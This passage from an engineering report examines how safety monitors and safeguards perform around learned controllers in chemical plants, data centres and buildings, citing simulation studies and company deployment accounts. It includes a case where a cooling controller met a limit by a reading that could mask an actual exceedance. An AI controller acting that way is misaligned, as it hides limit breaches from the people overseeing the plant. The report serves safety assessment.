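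Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this can happen in a simulation as well as in invented tables. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive a simulated car, and saved five versions during training. A conventional monitor with its own laser sensor could apply the brakes. Each version attempted 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations.

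The car first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The team then replayed the recorded commands and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
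|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the later version drove better than the earlier one, but the monitored car crashed more often. Averaged over the four levels, its crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. Assuming the monitor's coverage was unchanged would have led to a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

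The drop in coverage is firmer evidence than the rise in crashes. In standard traffic, the monitored crash rate rose by only 4%, which could easily be due to chance with 600 trips per version. The result also depends on which versions one compares. In standard traffic with the monitor, the first version crashed 0.228 times per km, so training as a whole made the monitored car much safer.

Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They followed a single course of training, the car was still very unsafe when it ended, and their method didn't let the monitor cause accidents. Nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal since, or looked for the effect in a process plant.

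The effect seems plausible at the reactor, because the failures an owner knows about are mostly the ones a monitor caught. If engineers retrain the controller on recorded alarms and handovers, they remove those failures first and leave the ones the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues list as an open question whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further.

An assessor should therefore ask for the number of missed failures as well as coverage. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) similarly distinguishes safety gain, the improvement from a monitor, from residual hazard, the danger that remains with it in place. In the invented case, the gain falls from 90 prevented failures to 8, while the residual hazard rises from 10 missed failures to 12. A real test would need many more runs, since a change from 10 to 12 could be chance. A better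 controller also makes coverage harder to measure because there are fewer failures to count. With 8 of 20 failures caught, true coverage could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

### What to retest after a change

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that owners need to quantitatively reassess the controller and monitor together whenever the learned component changes. They acknowledge this is much more work than testing each part separately. If the full set of 2,995 demands takes three weeks on the test bench, an owner who retrains every month will spend most of the year testing. Retraining once or twice a year, and only for a stated reason, is more realistic.

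Changes to the plant can be just as serious. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested a shielded learned controller for a simulated vehicle. When the vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker, the old shield allowed collisions because it still used the original stopping distance. Updating the shield's figures eliminated the collisions in all the settings tested, but the updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the controller improved its performance in some settings and made little difference in others. When a plant changes, engineers should therefore correct the safeguards before considering retraining.

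| Change | What to retest | What evidence remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Coverage, missed failures and filter corrections, in simulation and on real control hardware; then shadow running and a short supervised trial | Proofs of the filter and decision logic; the fallback's recoverable region, if the command limits are the same |
| Altered plant, such as a new jacket or product | The heat balance, joint limit, recoverable region and switching temperature; whether the trip still acts in time; the controller's behaviour in the new conditions | Proofs of the software, but not of the plant figures it uses |
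| Replaced or moved sensor | Its noise and delay, every alarm limit that uses it, the sensor-fault tests, and its independence from other sensors | Tests of safeguards that don't use the sensor |
| Changed alarm limit | Coverage, detection delay and false alarms; whether a handover still starts early enough | Tests of the controller and fallback by themselves |

Engineers should test a new alarm limit on recordings that they didn't use to choose it. If they try 20 limits on the same month of data and keep the best, that month will make the limit look better than it is.

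Nobody decides to make some changes, such as deposits building up in the jacket or valves wearing. The owner can set a retest trigger for each, such as the jacket losing 8% of its heat transfer. Alarms can also be triggers. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes that when a monitor detects a significant risk, the owner should consider what it means for the safety case, in addition to any immediate switch to a fallback.

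Small software changes are easy to overlook because they look like maintenance. Every test report should therefore list the versions of the controller, monitor, filter and settings that the engineers tested together. At each start-up, the decision logic can compare the listed versions with the installed ones and keep the reactor on the fallback controller if any differ.

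## What plants running learned controllers have reported

Only operating records, not tests before start-up, can show how often a learned controller needs its safeguards over years of production. A few companies have published something about their records. They describe energy savings and product quality in some detail but rarely report how often a safeguard had to act.

### Google's data centres and two commercial buildings

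In 2016 Google and DeepMind built an advisory system for data-centre cooling. Operators found its recommendations too much work to carry out and asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings without that work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen actions against a second set of limits. Operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Gasparik and colleagues mention eight safety mechanisms but don't report how often any of them rejected an action, or how often operators took over.

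*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have been a form of predictive control. The label matters little for the safeguards, since neural networks guided the choice of actions either way.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the later trials with Trane much more fully. One site was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. For three months at each site, control switched between it and Trane's conventional rules in a planned handover every day, so the learned controller ran each site for about 45 days, less any pauses.

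This is the only deployment described here in which the team compared how often the two controllers broke limits. In one of the trials, the learned controller kept plant readings within its limits about as often as the conventional rules did. But the team relaxed some limits after finding that both controllers were breaking them. It also excluded from its analysis the first two hours after each handover, when the effects of a bad handover would show.

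AI control ended when no safe action remained or when the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, and either company could also end it manually. Luo and colleagues mention that some exits from AI control helped them find faulty data, but they do not report how many exits occurred. Other problems they report include stuck sensors, conflicting limits that left no permitted action, and an early model that did not account for the effect of its own commands.

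One controller's response to a badly calibrated sensor was reported as an improvement. A chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared reading to 45 °F. This was correct if the shared thermometer was accurate, but if the chiller's thermometer was the accurate one, the water was 2 °F too warm and the records didn't show that the limit had been exceeded.

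The trials are also weak evidence for a hazardous plant because the controller kept learning during them. It retrained every day, and in 5% of its decisions it favoured actions whose predicted results were uncertain, in order to learn from them. Under the TR 5469 classification, a controller like the reactor's would have to stop learning before deployment.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

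ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has reported a much longer run. Its Yokkaichi plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In January 2022 a learned controller from the automation supplier Yokogawa took over the valves.

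Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The team trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. Operators then spent six months checking each recommendation and typing in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active, and operators could stop the AI.

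During the first 35 days (840 hours), nobody took over manually and the column made no off-specification product. Sakura says the controller has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model. That claim does not cover problems that began with a sensor or a valve. Even four years without any failure would only rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about one every 16 months.

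The count of zero takeovers also doesn't reflect some operators' doubts. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The calls suggest some operators didn't feel free to stop it without asking. A few minutes on the phone may do no harm in a task with 15 minutes between adjustments, but the reactor could trip within those few minutes.

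ENEOS Materials chose this column because conventional control hadn't managed it, so stopping the AI presumably returns the two valves to the operators. That would make a person the fallback, as Adelard expects. An adjustment every 15 minutes is manageable, but neither account mentions drills to keep operators in practice.

It is also unclear how long any one version of the controller has run. In a joint announcement with ENEOS Materials, Yokogawa (2023) said that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, Yokogawa said that a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old model would still have worked, but the four-year record may then combine shorter records from several versions.

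### Fadhili and Kawasaki

Yokogawa has since installed several learned controllers of the same kind at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where they run the unit that removes acid gases with a liquid called amine. Yokogawa (2025) describes introducing the controllers in three phases and says that they work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the interlocks remained intact. According to PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), Yokogawa's controller runs on a dedicated computer at level 2.5 or 3 of the plant network, so its commands need the kind of return path that NE 178 is meant to protect.

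Yokogawa reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention at Fadhili but gives no number. Fewer interventions could mean that the process is steadier, that the AI has taken over routine adjustments, or that operators are paying less attention. An Aramco executive quoted in the announcement welcomed the project but cited no results.

ENEOS Corporation, a separate company in the same group as ENEOS Materials, uses AI from the Japanese company Preferred Networks to run two units at its Kawasaki refinery, one that extracts butadiene and one that distils crude oil. Preferred Networks says that in an earlier two-day trial on the butadiene unit, the AI monitored 25 factors and adjusted 12 valves. ENEOS (2023) reports 13 factors and nine valves for the later tests and doesn't explain the smaller numbers. ENEOS (2024) says that the AI adjusts 13 valves on the crude oil unit and copes with changes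 of crude. ENEOS doesn't say how often operators had to step in, which limits the value of this claim as evidence about unusual conditions. Neither announcement describes any safeguards.

### Savings and safety results

| Deployment | Time under AI control | Performance reported | Safeguard actions reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months shown | Cooling efficiency gain rose from 12% to about 30% | No count | Gasparik and colleagues (operator and developer) |
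| Two commercial buildings | Alternate days for three months each | 9% and 13% less energy | Limits kept about as often as under conventional control; no count of exits | Luo and colleagues (developers and supplier) |
| Yokkaichi column | More than four years | About 40% less steam | No manual takeover in the first 840 hours; no later count | Control Global (operator's talk, supplier-sponsored) |
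| Kawasaki butadiene unit | Since January 2023 | More efficient than manual operation; no percentage | No count | ENEOS (operator and developer) |
| Kawasaki crude oil unit | Since January 2024 | Steadier and more efficient than manual operation; no percentage | No count | ENEOS (operator and developer) |
| Fadhili gas plant | Announced October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | No count | Yokogawa (supplier) |

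The savings in the building trials are the best supported, because the team alternated the controllers and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. Google compared its system with past performance, so other changes at the data centres could account for part of the gain. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa gives the 40% figure for Yokkaichi relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's steam. Control Global omits this detail. The Fadhili figures are initial results from an evaluation that was still under way.

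These savings don't measure safety, because the published figures don't show whether a controller saved steam or amine by steadying the process or by running closer to a limit.

### Advisory systems and language-model agents

Most of the newer announcements concern AI that advises people. At the chemical company Evonik, models recommend operating conditions at sites in Germany and Belgium, and operators review the recommendations before making changes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced the operators' dashboard. Evonik is also developing a way to send the models' results to control systems automatically, which would remove the operator's check, as Google did in 2018.

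At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a Honeywell system warns operators of developing problems. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports five successful forecasts, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. The article omits the numbers of false warnings and missed events, so the share of events the system forecasts is unknown. The refinery could measure both by logging forecasts for a while without showing them to operators, because a correct warning can look false if an operator acts on it and prevents the event.

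Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, worked with Honeywell to test more autonomous operation in a live plant. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) lists potential gains, such as 20% less downtime, and claims better process safety without a figure to support it.

Language-model agents have so far appeared in supporting roles. *経験者相当の速度・精度で新規故障の原因も特定できる設備故障診断分析エージェント技術* (Moriyama, 2026), abridged from a Hitachi article, describes an agent that diagnoses equipment faults. Engineers convert plant drawings into a structured map of how the parts connect, and the model applies an established method of accident analysis to it. In a trial with the manufacturer Daikin, it named causes with over 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for a general-purpose AI. Up to one diagnosis in ten could still be wrong, and most of Ung's students failed to correct a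 wrong diagnosis. Maintenance staff can at least inspect the suspected part before changing anything.

Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) describes agents that work with simulation and planning software. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* describes a platform that helps engineers at the Nigerian refinery evaluate adjustments. Honeywell, the supplier, estimates its benefit at more than $60 million a year. None of these announcements describes a language model that sends setpoints to a running plant, so Rosenthal's simulated column is the closest test of that arrangement discussed here.

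### Incidents

None of these accounts describes an accident or a near miss caused by a learned controller. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the companies chose what to publish, and HSE didn't ask about such events in its survey of British industry. Managers can also be unaware of repeated failures at their own site, as Buncefield's managers were of the sticking gauge.

Forecasts can't replace missing reports from plants. In Computertrends' *Chybující AI?*, Wam Voster of the consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2028 a misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. His example, a model that mistakes rising electricity demand for instability and disconnects whole regions, is hypothetical.

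### What operators should publish

Six numbers would let outsiders judge how well the safeguards around a learned controller work. The table compares them with what ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have published about the Yokkaichi column, one of the better documented cases.

| Figure | What it would show | Published for Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in control, by software version | How much experience supports the other figures | 840 hours for the first run, then "more than four years" |
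| Exits from the operating envelope | How often the plant left the conditions in which engineers had tested the AI | Not given |
| Handovers by cause, including failures that no monitor caught | Which safeguards act, and which failures they miss | No manual takeover in the first 840 hours; nothing later |
| False alarms from monitors | Whether operators have a reason to ignore or loosen them | Not given |
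| Trips per 1,000 hours, under AI and conventional control | Whether the AI changes the demand on the trip | Not given |
| Safeguards found faulty on test | Whether the protection was available when needed | Not given |

The Yokkaichi accounts only partly fill two rows of the table. They also omit how often the rule-based limits had to correct the AI, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI's record depends on those limits.

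Raw trip counts can mislead because they ignore operating hours. Suppose a plant has three trips in 6,000 hours under AI control and one in 2,000 hours under conventional control. The AI has three times as many trips but the same rate, 0.5 per 1,000 hours. Even equal rates could make the AI look better than it is if operators switch to conventional control for every start-up. The comparison should cover similar conditions, as the energy comparison in the building trials did.

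Plants already record some of this information. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that alarms at a Romanian refinery fell from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000 after engineers used new software to find and correct nuisance alarms. A plant can publish such a figure whether or not it runs a learned controller. The figure needs context, since 50,000 a month is nearly 12 every ten minutes across the refinery, and the guideline cited in the article allows one per operator in that time.

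The refinery now keeps its alarm history for nearly two months, up from four or five days. That is still too short to compare trip rates, so an owner who plans to install a learned controller should start keeping longer records while the conventional controller is still in use.

Rates per 1,000 hours disclose little about output. If companies object that such figures reveal commercially sensitive details, several owners could pool their records without naming individual plants, much as the Norwegian review of shutdown valves and transmitters combined data from six installations.
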